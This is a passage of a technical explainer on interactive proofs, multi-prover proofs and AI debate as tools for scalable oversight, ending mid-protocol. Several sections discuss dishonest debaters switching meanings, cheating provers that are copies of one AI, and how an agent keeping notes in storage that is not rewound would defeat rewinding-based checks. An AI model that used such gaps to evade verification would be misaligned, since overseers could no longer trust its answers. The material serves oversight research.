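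Suppose a circuit of s logic gates, each with two inputs, computes the function. Alice claims that the output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob points to one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or to the output gate if Alice has written 1 there. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log s bits (logarithms are to base 2), and then three of Alice's bits, for the gate and its two inputs, so the judge reads log s + 3 bits in total.

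For a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, Alice writes more than a billion bits and the judge reads 33. The judge can read so few because Bob finds the error, which may require him to recompute the whole circuit. Without Bob, a judge who checked one gate at random would have a 2⁻³⁰ chance of catching a single wrong gate.

The debate can also be shorter if the circuit consists of "and" and "or" gates. The debaters start at the output and take turns choosing which wire to follow back until they reach an input, much as they choose values in the quantifier game. The judge reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth, the length of its longest path. For a circuit with a million gates and depth 1,000, the judge reads at most 1,001 bits, compared with 23 if Alice writes out every gate.

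The main theorem of the 2026 paper is that debates with a polynomial-time judge decide exactly the functions that debates can decide when the judge reads only O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times the logarithm of the input length n. Strictly, the class is PSPACE/poly, in which the judge also gets a polynomial-length advice string that depends only on n.

In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, the judge's final check is a circuit with at most nᵏ gates for some k. After the debate, Alice writes out all the gate values and Bob points to an error, so a new judge reads only k·log n + 3 bits. Conversely, a judge who reads a·log n bits can reach fewer than nᵃ different positions, even if each answer determines where to look next. The debate can therefore be shortened to polynomial length, with a table of where to look next as the advice.

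(The paper calls this method cross-examination. The rule of that name in the next section is stronger, because it lets a debater question separate copies of the opponent, and it reaches NEXP.)

The same counting gives a lower bound. If a function depends on all n input bits, the positions that the judge could read must include every one of them, so the judge must read more than log n bits. Letting the judge toss coins and err with probability 1/3 lowers this bound by at most about three bits. For a million-bit input, the minimum is roughly 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that about 20 bits are also enough for any problem, but if the judge's check takes n³ gates, their theorem guarantees only that about 63 are enough.

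*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) showed that a judge who tosses O(log n) coins can decide any language in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The debaters encode their statements so that a few random samples are likely to reveal errors. This result doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the constant leaves out the bits of the input that the judge reads.

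### A link to circuit lower bounds

Complexity theorists have long tried to prove that particular functions need large circuits. According to the 2026 paper, the best bound for an explicit function in NP was about 5n gates. Debate query complexity offers another route. Suppose someone proved that, for some function in NP, the judge must read at least log n + 6 bits. Since log s + 3 bits are always enough, it would follow that

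log s + 3 ≥ log n + 6, and therefore s ≥ 8n.

For inputs of about a million bits, this means showing that the judge needs 26 bits, six more than the general lower bound of 20. Such a proof would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, so either it is very hard to find or debate offers a new way to prove circuit lower bounds. This approach can't settle P versus NP, because it can never show that a problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size. Every language in NP is also in PSPACE, so O(log n) bits are always enough for the judge to decide it.

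## Several provers who cannot talk to each other, and MIP = NEXP

In debate, the second prover helps the judge because it competes against the first. A second prover can help even when both argue for the same false claim, provided they can't talk to each other. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, compare this to questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may have prepared an alibi together, but neither knows what the interrogator is asking the other.

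Ben-Or and colleagues wanted to use the model for cryptography. With two separated provers, they could build proofs for every language in NP that reveal nothing except that the claim is true, without assuming that any problem is hard to compute. They left open whether two provers could convince a verifier of more claims than a single prover could.

### The definition

The provers P₁, …, Pₖ have unlimited computing power, and the verifier V runs in polynomial time and tosses private coins. Beforehand, the provers may agree on any strategy and share a random string. Once the protocol starts, each prover's messages can depend only on the input x, on what they agreed, and on its own conversation with V. A language L is in MIP, short for multi-prover interactive proofs, if some V satisfies two conditions:

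- Completeness: for every x in L, some provers make V accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: for every x not in L, no provers make V accept with probability above 1/3.

A shared random string doesn't help cheating provers, for the same reason that coin tosses don't help a single cheating prover. V must keep its coins private, because a prover who saw them could work out what V is asking the other prover. The timing of messages could also leak information, so the protocol fixes their order in advance. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that two provers can do anything that k provers can, and that honest provers can always convince V of true claims.

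### The clause–variable game

A bracket in a 3-SAT formula, such as (x or y or not z), is called a clause. Suppose two provers claim that a formula is satisfiable, and each clause contains three different variables. One round goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random clause, and then picks one of its three variables at random.
2. It asks the first prover for the values of all three variables in the clause.
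3. It asks the second prover for the value of the chosen variable, without naming the clause.
4. It accepts if the three values make the clause true and the two provers agree on the chosen variable.

If the formula is satisfiable, both provers can answer from the same satisfying assignment, and the verifier always accepts.

Now suppose that every assignment breaks at least a fraction ε of the clauses. The second prover sees only the name of a variable, so its answers form a fixed assignment A. With probability at least ε, the verifier picks a clause that A breaks. To make that clause true, the first prover must give at least one of its three variables a different value from A's, and the verifier compares that variable with probability at least 1/3. The verifier therefore accepts with probability at most 1 − ε/3.

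For example, negating some, all or none of x, y and z gives eight possible clauses. Every assignment breaks exactly one of the eight, so ε = 1/8. No formula of this kind has a larger ε, because a random assignment breaks each clause with probability 1/8. The provers can reach the bound of 23/24, or about 96%, by both answering from the same assignment, except that the first prover flips one value when asked about the broken clause.

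After about 108 sequential rounds, the error falls to 1%. Talking between rounds wouldn't help the provers, because the bound holds for each round regardless of what happened before.

A single prover that received both questions would pass every time, because it could choose three values that satisfy the clause and repeat one of them in answer to the other question.

The game works poorly if ε is tiny. If the best assignment breaks only one clause out of 400, the provers survive a round with probability 1,199/1,200. The verifier then needs about 5,500 rounds to reach an error of 1%, so reading the whole assignment would be simpler.

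### Two provers as one long written proof

The same method works for any verifier that checks a written proof by looking up q of its entries. The verifier asks the first prover for all q entries and the second prover for one of them, picked at random. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the original check has soundness error s, the two-prover version has soundness error at most 1 − (1 − s)/q. In the clause–variable game, q = 3 and s = 1 − ε, which gives the bound above.

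The written proof may be exponentially long because nobody has to send it, and the provers only need to answer as if they were reading from it. Conversely, a written table can replace the provers by listing each prover's reply to every possible conversation. Lance Fortnow, John Rompel and Michael Sipser proved that the two models are equally powerful.

In an ordinary interactive proof, by contrast, the single prover's later answers can depend on earlier questions. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991), in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, call this a "seemingly slight difference", but it appears to account for the whole increase in power from PSPACE to NEXP.

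The table also shows that MIP is no larger than NEXP. A machine that receives the table as a witness can run V on every coin string, in exponential time, and count how often V accepts. The polynomial-space search that works for a single prover fails here because each prover has to give the same reply in all branches of the game tree that look the same to it, so the best reply in one branch depends on the others. Planning for a team whose members can't share their observations, the NEXP problem from the first section, is hard for the same reason.

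### Making one broken clause visible

Babai and colleagues proved the other direction, that every language in NEXP has a two-prover proof. They start from a 3-SAT formula with 2ⁿ variables and exponentially many clauses, where a small circuit determines which clauses occur. Each variable has an n-bit name, so an assignment A is a function from n-bit strings to {0, 1}. The clause–variable game fails here because an assignment may violate only one clause, which the verifier would almost never pick.

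The first step is to encode the assignment so that every error spreads. The honest provers extend A to a polynomial Â that equals A at zeros and ones and has degree at most 1 in each variable. For n = 2, suppose that A is 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at the other three points. Then

Â(x, y) = 1 − y + xy.

If A(1, 1) changes from 1 to 0, the polynomial becomes 1 − y, which differs from the original wherever x and y are both nonzero. At (5, 7), for example, the value changes from 29 to −6.

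Next, the verifier must check that the provers' table contains such a polynomial. It picks random lines parallel to an axis, looks up three points on each, and checks that the three values fit a linear function. This low-degree test can't detect a few altered entries, but a table with a high probability of passing agrees with such a polynomial at nearly all points.

Finally, the provers have to show that no clause is broken. For the clause (x_u or x_v or not x_w), consider the product

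(1 − Â(u)) · (1 − Â(v)) · Â(w).

This expression is zero if the assignment satisfies the clause. Multiplying it by a polynomial version of the circuit removes clauses that don't occur in the formula. Extra variables for the circuit's gates keep the degree low. The sum of the squares of these terms is zero exactly when every term is zero, since squares of whole numbers can't cancel.

The provers run sum-check, the protocol from the section on IP = PSPACE, on the claim that this total is zero. At the end, the verifier needs the value of one term at a random point. It computes the circuit's part itself and looks up three values of Â in the table. If 1% of the table's entries are wrong, the three lookups add at most three percentage points to sum-check's error. One prover can carry out sum-check while the other answers the lookups in place of the written table. With the consistency check above,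 the procedure becomes a two-prover proof.

Because NP ≠ NEXP is known, this theorem proves that interaction lets a verifier check claims outside NP, which IP = PSPACE does not prove. It also shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check claims that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can decide. Babai and colleagues note that nobody has ruled out BPP = NEXP, so a randomized polynomial-time algorithm might still decide these claims without provers. The theorem fails relative to some oracles, as the next section explains.

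In a variant called MIP\*, the provers may share entangled quantum particles. They can't use these to send messages, but they can coordinate their answers in ways that no shared random string allows. This could help dishonest provers cheat, but Ito and Vidick (2012) proved in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* that MIP\* still contains NEXP. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that MIP\* = RE, the class of languages for which some program confirms every "yes" but may run forever on a "no". RE includes the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide.

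### Probabilistically checkable proofs

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a written proof that a verifier checks by reading a few randomly chosen places. MIP = NEXP implies that every language in NEXP has exponentially long proofs that a verifier can check in polynomial time. According to *Lecture 26*, a set of course notes on the theorem, attempts to scale this result down to NP eventually led to the PCP theorem:

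Every language L in NP has a polynomial-time verifier that, on an input x of length n, tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits of a polynomial-length proof. If x is in L, there is a proof that the verifier always accepts. If x is not in L, the verifier accepts any given proof with probability at most 1/2.

The verifier reads the same number of bits however long the proof is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that three bits are enough for a nontrivial check. By contrast, a verifier who skips even one bit of an ordinary NP witness may miss the only mistake.

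The proof of the theorem in EPFL's online course on probabilistic proofs combines two PCPs. The outer PCP has a polynomial-length proof, and its verifier reads a logarithmic number of bits. The inner PCP proves that these bits would satisfy the outer verifier. The inner proof is exponentially long in the size of this check, but the check is tiny, and the inner verifier reads only a constant number of bits.

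The PCP theorem also solves the problem of tiny ε in the clause–variable game. The verifier has only polynomially many coin strings, and each one leads to a test of a few bits, which a fixed number of clauses can express. Together, these clauses form a 3-SAT formula that is satisfiable if x is in L. If x is not in L, every assignment fails at least half of the tests and so violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses. Two provers can therefore prove any claim in NP with constant error and only four bits sent per round.

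Such a gap can also show that approximate answers are hard to find. In *Interactive Proofs and the Hardness of Approximating Cliques*, Feige, Goldwasser and colleagues applied this idea to finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network. The network has one user for each combination of a coin string and a set of answers that would make the verifier accept. Two users are friends if their answers don't contradict each other. A group of mutual friends corresponds to a partly written proof, and its size is the number of coin strings on which the verifier accepts. If the largest group is at least twice as large for true claims as for false ones, an algorithm that estimated its size to within a factor of less than two could decide the original language.

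A PCP is too long for a prover to send if the verifier is to save time. A later section explains how hashing lets a prover commit to a PCP in a short message.

### Why playing all rounds at once is harder

To save time, the verifier could send the questions for all 108 rounds of the clause–variable game at once. With a single prover, the error of k parallel rounds is at most sᵏ, but a game by Uriel Feige shows that this bound can fail with two provers.

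The verifier sends Carol a random bit x and Dan an independent random bit y. Each replies with a name, Carol or Dan, and a bit. They win if their replies are identical and the bit is the one the named player received. If both name Carol, for example, Dan has to guess x. Their best strategy wins with probability 1/2.

Now the verifier plays two games at once, sending x₁ and x₂ to Carol and y₁ and y₂ to Dan. Carol and Dan can still win both with probability 1/2, rather than the 1/4 one would expect. They agree to name Carol in the first game and Dan in the second. Carol gives the bit x₁ in both games, and Dan gives y₂ in both. Dan's guess in the first game and Carol's guess in the second are both right if x₁ = y₂ and both wrong otherwise, so they either win both games or lose both.

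The provers can win all 40 parallel games with probability 2⁻²⁰ by pairing them up in this way, compared with only 2⁻⁴⁰ if they play each game independently. The single-prover proof multiplied the best chance of success for each question. That step fails here because neither prover sees all the questions, and each can use its question from one game to choose its answer in another.

Ran Raz proved that the error still falls exponentially. If the provers win one game with probability v < 1, there is a constant v′ < 1 such that they win k parallel games with probability at most (v′)ᵏ. The constant v′ depends on v and the answer length, and it may be much closer to 1 than v is. Sequential rounds avoid this loss but take more exchanges.

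### Cross-examination in debate

Ordinary debate can't reach beyond PSPACE, because its transcript is too short to hold an exponentially long object. In the halving debate about a long simulation, Alice has to give the machine's state at the midpoint. If the state is too large to write down, she can only describe it, and she can fill in the missing details later to suit whichever half Bob attacks.

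Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe the same problem in *Writeup*, a report on debates between people at OpenAI. One of their puzzles involved an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't imply a spill. If it includes the air, an increase would imply a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

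Their solution is cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know what happened afterwards, so it can't adjust its answer to fit the later debate. The questioner can try about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

In theory, this rule takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose Alice claims that an exponentially long 3-SAT formula is satisfiable:

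1. Bob questions copies of Alice from the start of the debate, asking each for the value of one variable. If the copies are deterministic, their answers form a fixed assignment A.
2. If A breaks a clause, Bob names that clause.
3. Alice gives values for its three variables. To make the clause true, she has to change at least one of A's values.
4. Bob shows the judge a copy's answer for that variable, and Alice loses because she has contradicted herself.

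If the formula is satisfiable, Alice and her copies can all answer from the same satisfying assignment, so Bob can't find an unsatisfied clause or a contradiction. The judge sees only one clause and a few values.

This is the clause–variable game with Bob choosing the questions. He can pick the one broken clause that a random choice would miss, so the protocol needs no polynomials. Babai and colleagues mention an older result with the same structure, Gary Peterson and John Reif's game for NEXP. Two players who can't communicate try to establish a claim, and a third, who talks to both, tries to refute it. MIP = NEXP shows that a verifier with random coins can replace the third player, just as random challenges replace Bob in IP = PSPACE.

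| | MIP | Debate with cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| What the provers want | All want the verifier to accept | They want opposite verdicts |
| Who chooses the questions | The verifier, using private coins | The opponent |
| What must stay separate | The provers, during the protocol | Copies of a debater, from the moment of copying |
| Who must be honest for a false claim to fail | Nobody except the verifier | The opponent, who must also find the error |

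The provers in MIP could be two copies of the same dishonest AI system. The definition allows them to agree on everything in advance, so shared weights and goals don't weaken the guarantee, but a shared file or message log would. Cross-examination needs similar isolation between copies, and also an honest opponent with enough computing power. The next section covers a related method, in which the verifier rewinds one prover instead of separating two.

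Another problem is that zero-sum play between copies may have no equilibrium. Barnes and colleagues suspect this because a debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. They compare the game to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and teammates lose if they choose different moves. Opponents can predict any fixed rule the players follow, but if each player picks at random, teammates match only a third of the time. An honest debater with a true claim can commit to one set of answers, but training may not settle on that strategy.

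Reaching NEXP also depends on optimal play. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger says a proposal accesses a class if a polynomial-time human has a strategy under which every optimal model answers all problems in the class correctly. A commenter on the post objects that no physical machine can play optimally on problems outside P, so an argument about optimal models doesn't establish that the models people train are safe. This objection is serious for cross-examination because Bob may have to find a single broken clause among exponentially many.

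## Proofs about computations that consult an oracle

The proofs of IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP turn a computation into a polynomial, which requires a description of every step. A computation that relies on human judgement has steps that nobody can describe like this. Complexity theorists treat such a step as a call to an oracle 𝒪, and write IP^𝒪 and PSPACE^𝒪 for the versions of IP and PSPACE in which all parties may call 𝒪. A theorem relativizes if it remains true for every oracle.

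Many arguments in earlier sections relativize because they depend only on the results of running machines. For instance, a polynomial-space machine can still evaluate the whole game tree of an interactive proof if it can call the same oracle as the verifier, so IP^𝒪 ⊆ PSPACE^𝒪 always holds. The proof of the reverse inclusion relies on sum-check, and that inclusion fails for most oracles.

### Why parity has no short check

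*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) uses parity to prove that IP^𝒪 is smaller than PSPACE^𝒪 with probability 1 if independent coin tosses determine the oracle's answers.

Suppose a computation asks an oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs 1 if the number of "yes" answers is odd. When the number is odd, the honest prover gets the claim that the output is 1 accepted with probability at least 2/3. If a single answer changes, the claim becomes false, but a cheating prover can behave exactly as the honest prover did, and the verifier sees a difference only if it asks the oracle that question. To bring the chance of acceptance down to 1/3, the verifier must ask it with probability at least 1/3. The same is true of each of the 1,000 questions, so the verifier must ask more than 333 of them on average.

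The full proof involves 2ⁿ possible oracle queries. A machine with polynomial memory can make them all and track the parity of the answers in one bit, but a polynomial-time verifier can make only a tiny fraction of them. Each verifier program therefore errs on more than a third of all oracles at every large enough n. Its chance of being right at i widely spaced values of n is at most (2/3)ⁱ, which shrinks to zero as i grows. Since there are only countably many verifier programs, they all fail on a random oracle with probability 1. The argument doesn't depend on the number of provers, and Chang and colleagues report that MIP^𝒪 is likewise smaller than NEXP^𝒪 for almost all oracles.

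Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, in *Relativization*, trace the use of oracles in questions about complexity classes to Baker, Gill and Solovay, who in 1975 found one oracle for which P equals NP and another for which it doesn't. No relativizing proof can settle a question whose answer depends on the oracle, and many theorists took such conflicts as a sign that a question was too hard to settle. IP versus PSPACE also had conflicting oracles, but Shamir proved that the two classes are equal.

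### Field elements that a black box can't handle

At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates a polynomial at a random point such as (5, 7). If the formula contains a call 𝒪(x, y), the verifier needs a value for 𝒪(5, 7), but the oracle accepts only zeros and ones. This value can depend on all four of the oracle's answers, as with the polynomial 1 − y + xy in the previous section, and for n-bit questions it can depend on all 2ⁿ.

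Debate avoids this problem because the judge in the quantifier game evaluates the formula only at zeros and ones, and can ask the oracle whenever the formula includes an oracle query. The theorem that debate decides exactly PSPACE therefore relativizes. With an honest and capable opponent, the halving method from the prime-counting debate settles the parity of 1,000 oracle answers in ten rounds, and the judge asks the oracle only one question.

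Aaronson and Wigderson's *Algebrization* (2008) described a middle case, in which the verifier has a stronger oracle. This oracle evaluates a low-degree polynomial that agrees with 𝒪 at zeros and ones, and the verifier can query it at other field elements too. The verifier can then finish sum-check, since it needs the oracle only in the last step. With this oracle, every language in PSPACE^𝒪 has an interactive proof and every language in NEXP^𝒪 has a multi-prover proof. Aaronson and Wigderson say that theorems that hold in this sense "algebrize".

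The extra values can be very informative. If the polynomial has degree at most 1 in each variable, setting every variable to 1/2 gives the average of all the oracle's answers. For example, 1 − y + xy gives 3/4, because three of the four answers are 1. Modulo a large enough prime, one such query reveals the parity of all 1,000 answers. However, algebrization is less tidy than relativization. *Affine Relativization* points out that a conclusion drawn from algebrizing statements is not itself known to algebrize.

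### A heuristic for AI safety

Chen and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that AISI's alignment team proposed in 2025: to be relevant to AI safety, "an interactive proof result must relativize". The team reasons that human verifiers look like oracles, and that nobody can evaluate human judgement at elements of a finite field.

The rule applies only where people, or something equally messy, do the verifying. If a program can check the answers mathematically, as with the self-proving models in a later section, arithmetization is still available. The team also presents the rule as a heuristic, without precisely defining a non-relativizing result, and would welcome a counterexample because non-relativizing methods are often stronger. Relativizing is also not enough by itself, because an oracle that all parties share represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the AI system's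 intuition.

The team compares what each kind of proof system needs in order to reach a given class:

| Class | Without an oracle, using algebra | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate | Two competing provers with cross-examination |
| RE | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers who can point into a memory of unlimited size |

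The RE row is of only mathematical interest, because no real computer has unlimited memory. In the other rows, proof systems that relativize require an assumption about the provers. Every system in the right-hand column relies on an honest and capable opponent, whereas all the provers in the middle column may be dishonest.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

A single prover is not enough for some computations that use an oracle, such as parity. Chen and colleagues therefore consider only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If later questions depend on earlier answers, one wrong answer can alter many later questions. The definition counts only the wrong answers themselves and assumes that the altered questions are answered correctly.

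Suppose a computation outputs "yes" if more than half of 1,000 answers are "yes", and 700 are. Changing any 199 answers leaves at least 501 "yes" answers, so on this input the computation tolerates errors in 19.9% of the answers. If the computation instead outputs the parity of the number of "yes" answers, it tolerates no errors, because changing any single answer changes the output.

If a prover writes down a list of oracle answers that leads a robust computation to a false output, more than a fraction ε of the list must be wrong. The probability that t random spot checks all miss the errors is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. For ε = 0.1 and t = 44, this bound is about 1%, regardless of the list's length.

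Spot checks are not sufficient by themselves. The prover must not be able to adjust the list after learning which entries the verifier will check, and it must not replace the computation's questions with easier ones. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol by Chen and colleagues works like this:

1. The prover runs the computation and records a list Q of its questions and the oracle's answers.
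2. The prover shows that the computation accepts if it takes its answers from Q. For this, the two parties use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input. The verifier has to reject only if the input differs from every acceptable one in at least a fraction ε of its entries.
3. The verifier names the entries it wants to read, and the prover sends them.
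4. The verifier puts these questions to the oracle and compares the answers.
5. The prover shows that the computation really does ask these questions on input x. This step involves no oracle calls, so an ordinary interactive proof can handle it.

If steps 4 and 5 succeed, the entries the prover sent match the true list, except with a small probability of error. When the claim is false, the computation rejects the true list and, by robustness, every list close to it. The verifier has therefore read entries from a list that is far from any the computation accepts, so the proof of proximity is very likely to make the verifier reject.

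When questions depend on earlier answers, step 5 would itself involve the oracle, so the protocol works backwards through the levels of dependence, with one proof of proximity per level. The intermediate steps need not be robust, so several lists close to the true one might pass, and the prover could switch between them. To prevent this, the prover must first send a checksum of each level's list. No two lists close to the true one have the same checksum, so at most one of them matches the checksum the prover sent.

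A third protocol uses cryptography. The prover commits to the whole list with a short hash and shows that it knows a list that matches the hash and makes the computation accept. The verifier then checks 2/ε random entries.

The resource requirements in the table below omit constant factors, logarithmic factors, and factors that depend on the desired error. The input has n bits, and the computation is a circuit of depth D with ℓ oracle calls. The calls are arranged in d levels, and each call can depend on answers from earlier levels.

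| Setting | Sound against | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | Any prover | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D |
| Robust, dependent questions | Any prover | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD |
| Robust, dependent questions | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | n | 1 | Logarithmic |

The protocols that are sound against any prover reduce oracle queries more than other work. With a million oracle calls and ε = 0.1, the term εℓ alone is 100,000. The verifier can choose an ε below the largest value the computation allows. Lowering ε to 0.001 reduces this term to 1,000 but raises 1/ε from 10 to 1,000. This is worthwhile only if the extra questions to people take little time and money.

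The low-degree protocol doesn't need robustness. It assumes, as algebrization does, that the verifier can query the oracle at field elements. The prover commits to polynomials G and F, where G(i) is the computation's i-th question and F(i) is the claimed answer. The prover then shows that the computation accepts with these questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point u and uses its single query to check that F(u) = 𝒪(G(u)). For a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, a false F passes this check at no more than 10⁸ points, so in a field of size 2¹²⁸ it passes with probability below 10⁻³⁰.

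Chen and colleagues suggest that such an oracle could represent a database like the web, because any database has a low-degree extension. But someone the verifier trusts has to compute the extension's values, and each value can depend on every entry. Human judgement has no known low-degree extension.

### Rewinding one prover instead of separating two

Guan and colleagues keep the robustness condition and give the verifier control over the prover's machine, which classical verifiers lacked. In their rewindable interactive proofs, the verifier can save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. Formally, the prover is a function from the history of the verifier's messages to a reply, and the verifier can evaluate this function on any history.

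A prover restored to a save point doesn't know what the verifier asked after that point, just as a prover in a separate room doesn't know what the verifier asked the other prover. Any multi-prover protocol therefore works with one rewindable prover, with the same soundness error. The verifier labels each message with its intended prover's number and rewinds so that each reply depends only on messages with the same label. Two separate provers can also imitate a rewindable one, with a larger error. Rewinding thus gives the power of MIP but doesn't remove the parity barrier, so the computation must still be robust.

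In the protocol for robust computations, the prover works out all the oracle answers and gate values and encodes them so that any error spreads through the text. To read a symbol, the verifier restores the prover to the moment when the text was complete and asks for that symbol, so the prover doesn't have to send the whole text. The verifier checks that the gate values are consistent, then compares randomly chosen oracle answers with the oracle itself. For ε = 0.1, 18 samples miss the errors with probability at most 1/6. The other checks together miss a lie with probability at most 1/6, so the soundness error is at most 1/3, and repetition reduces it further.

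The verifier reads the circuit once. After that, its running time grows with the lengths of the input and output and with 1/ε, but only logarithmically with the size of the circuit. The honest prover's running time is linear in the size of the computation when ε is not too small. The guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power.

The guarantee fails if the prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent's answers would no longer be independent if it could write a note to an outside file after one question and read it after the next. The verifier must therefore restore everything the prover can write to, which is easier for a model in a sealed virtual machine than for an agent with internet access. A customer who reaches a model through another company's servers can't rewind it.

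Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle is a small classifier that sees six pixels of an image and says whether it predicts a given digit. It classifies 59.4% of random six-pixel views correctly. The computation asks about many random views of one image and takes a majority vote. For 50 images, with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the median results include:

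| Oracle calls in the computation | Verifier's queries | Verifier's time relative to direct evaluation | Prover's time relative to direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ = 256 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 2²² ≈ 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of queries hardly changes because the median robustness stays between 0.30 and 0.32. Direct evaluation was unusually fast here because the oracle's answers came from a table computed in advance. If each answer required a person or a large model, the verifier would save time even on much smaller computations.

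This experiment measures the resources the protocol uses but doesn't show that anyone needs it. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could estimate a majority vote without a prover by sampling about as many views. They also selected images for which the smallest computation had a robustness of at least 1/8. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test computations did neither.

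In a second experiment, they took Flock, a fast proof system for computations without oracles, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting, which is acceptable because a rewindable prover gets only one attempt per run, in view of the verifier, while Flock's prover works offline and can retry until it gets lucky.

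### What replaces the honest opponent

Chen and colleagues set out to avoid debate's assumption of an honest opponent, and Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any model. Their protocols don't need an honest opponent, but they require robustness instead, which rules out many computations that debate can handle, including the parity example.

The case for robustness is that people make mistakes, so an output that depends on one person's answer doesn't mean much. This is convincing for tasks that combine many judgments, such as grading an essay on a hundred criteria. It is less convincing for a long argument that is valid only if every step is. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, changing the answer about that step changes the verdict from "invalid" to "valid".

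Chen and colleagues suggest using redundancy for robustness, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help with the 1,000-step argument. If nine people judge each step, five wrong answers out of 9,000 are enough to get one bad step accepted. Finding at least one of those five with 99% probability takes more than 5,000 random checks, whereas asking one person about every step takes only 1,000. To help, redundancy would have to make every error show up in a large share of the answers. Chen and colleagues list how to do this in general as an open question.

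They also leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust, and how to verify a task that nobody knows how to do. In all their protocols, the verifier has a description of the computation and lacks only the resources to run it.

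## Protocols whose honest prover is efficient

The protocols behind IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP limit the verifier's running time, but their honest provers need exponential time. No trained model can do that much computation, so a guarantee that the honest prover succeeds is of little use to an AI developer.

In *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum limit the honest prover to polynomial time. They call such provers "muggles", J. K. Rowling's word for people without magical powers, to contrast them with Merlin. Scaling down the older protocols doesn't meet this limit, because their honest provers take more than polynomial time even for problems solvable with logarithmic memory.

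Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, calls an interactive proof doubly-efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time, which is not much longer than it takes to read the input. Soundness still has to hold against provers with unlimited computing power. A polynomial-time verifier could solve any such problem alone by running the honest prover's algorithm, so the prover only saves it time. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a sensor that delegates verifying a digital signature to a mainframe.

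### A network without three mutual friends

Some doubly-efficient proofs need only sum-check. Suppose a server claims that a network of n users contains no three who are all friends with each other. Let A(u, v) be 1 if u and v are friends and 0 otherwise. The claim is true exactly when the sum of

A(u, v) · A(v, w) · A(u, w)

over all triples of users is zero. If we write the users' names in binary and extend A to a polynomial, the server can prove this with sum-check. The honest prover finishes in polynomial time because the sum has only n³ terms.

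For 1,000 users, each name has ten bits, so the protocol takes 30 rounds. Each variable has degree at most 2, so the soundness error is at most 60/|F|. At the end, the verifier evaluates the polynomial for A at three points, and each evaluation takes about as long as reading the network.

The same method works for groups of any fixed size t, with about nᵗ terms. The verifier's time stays close to the size of the network, while Goldreich cites a conjecture that finding such a group takes at least n^(ct) steps for some constant c.

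### From the output to the inputs, one layer at a time

The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol covers many more computations. It treats a computation as a circuit whose gates form layers, with the output at the top and the inputs at the bottom. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The prover claims a value for the output, and the protocol turns a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer below until it reaches a claim about the inputs.

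If we number the gates of each layer in binary, their values form a function on strings of zeros and ones. Let Wᵢ be the polynomial that extends this function for layer i, with degree at most 1 in each variable. Layer 0 is the output. Then for any point z,

Wᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Wᵢ₊₁(b) · Wᵢ₊₁(c)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of gates b and c in the layer below. The polynomials addᵢ and multᵢ describe the wiring. For example, addᵢ(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z adds the values of b and c, and 0 if it doesn't. The two sides of the equation agree at zeros and ones and have degree at most 1 in each variable of z, so they agree everywhere.

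To get from a claim about Wᵢ(z) to the next layer, the two parties do the following:

1. They run sum-check on the equation. At the end, the verifier needs the value of Wᵢ₊₁ at two random points b\* and c\*, which it can't compute without evaluating the circuit.
2. The prover states both values. The verifier evaluates the wiring polynomials itself and checks that everything fits together.
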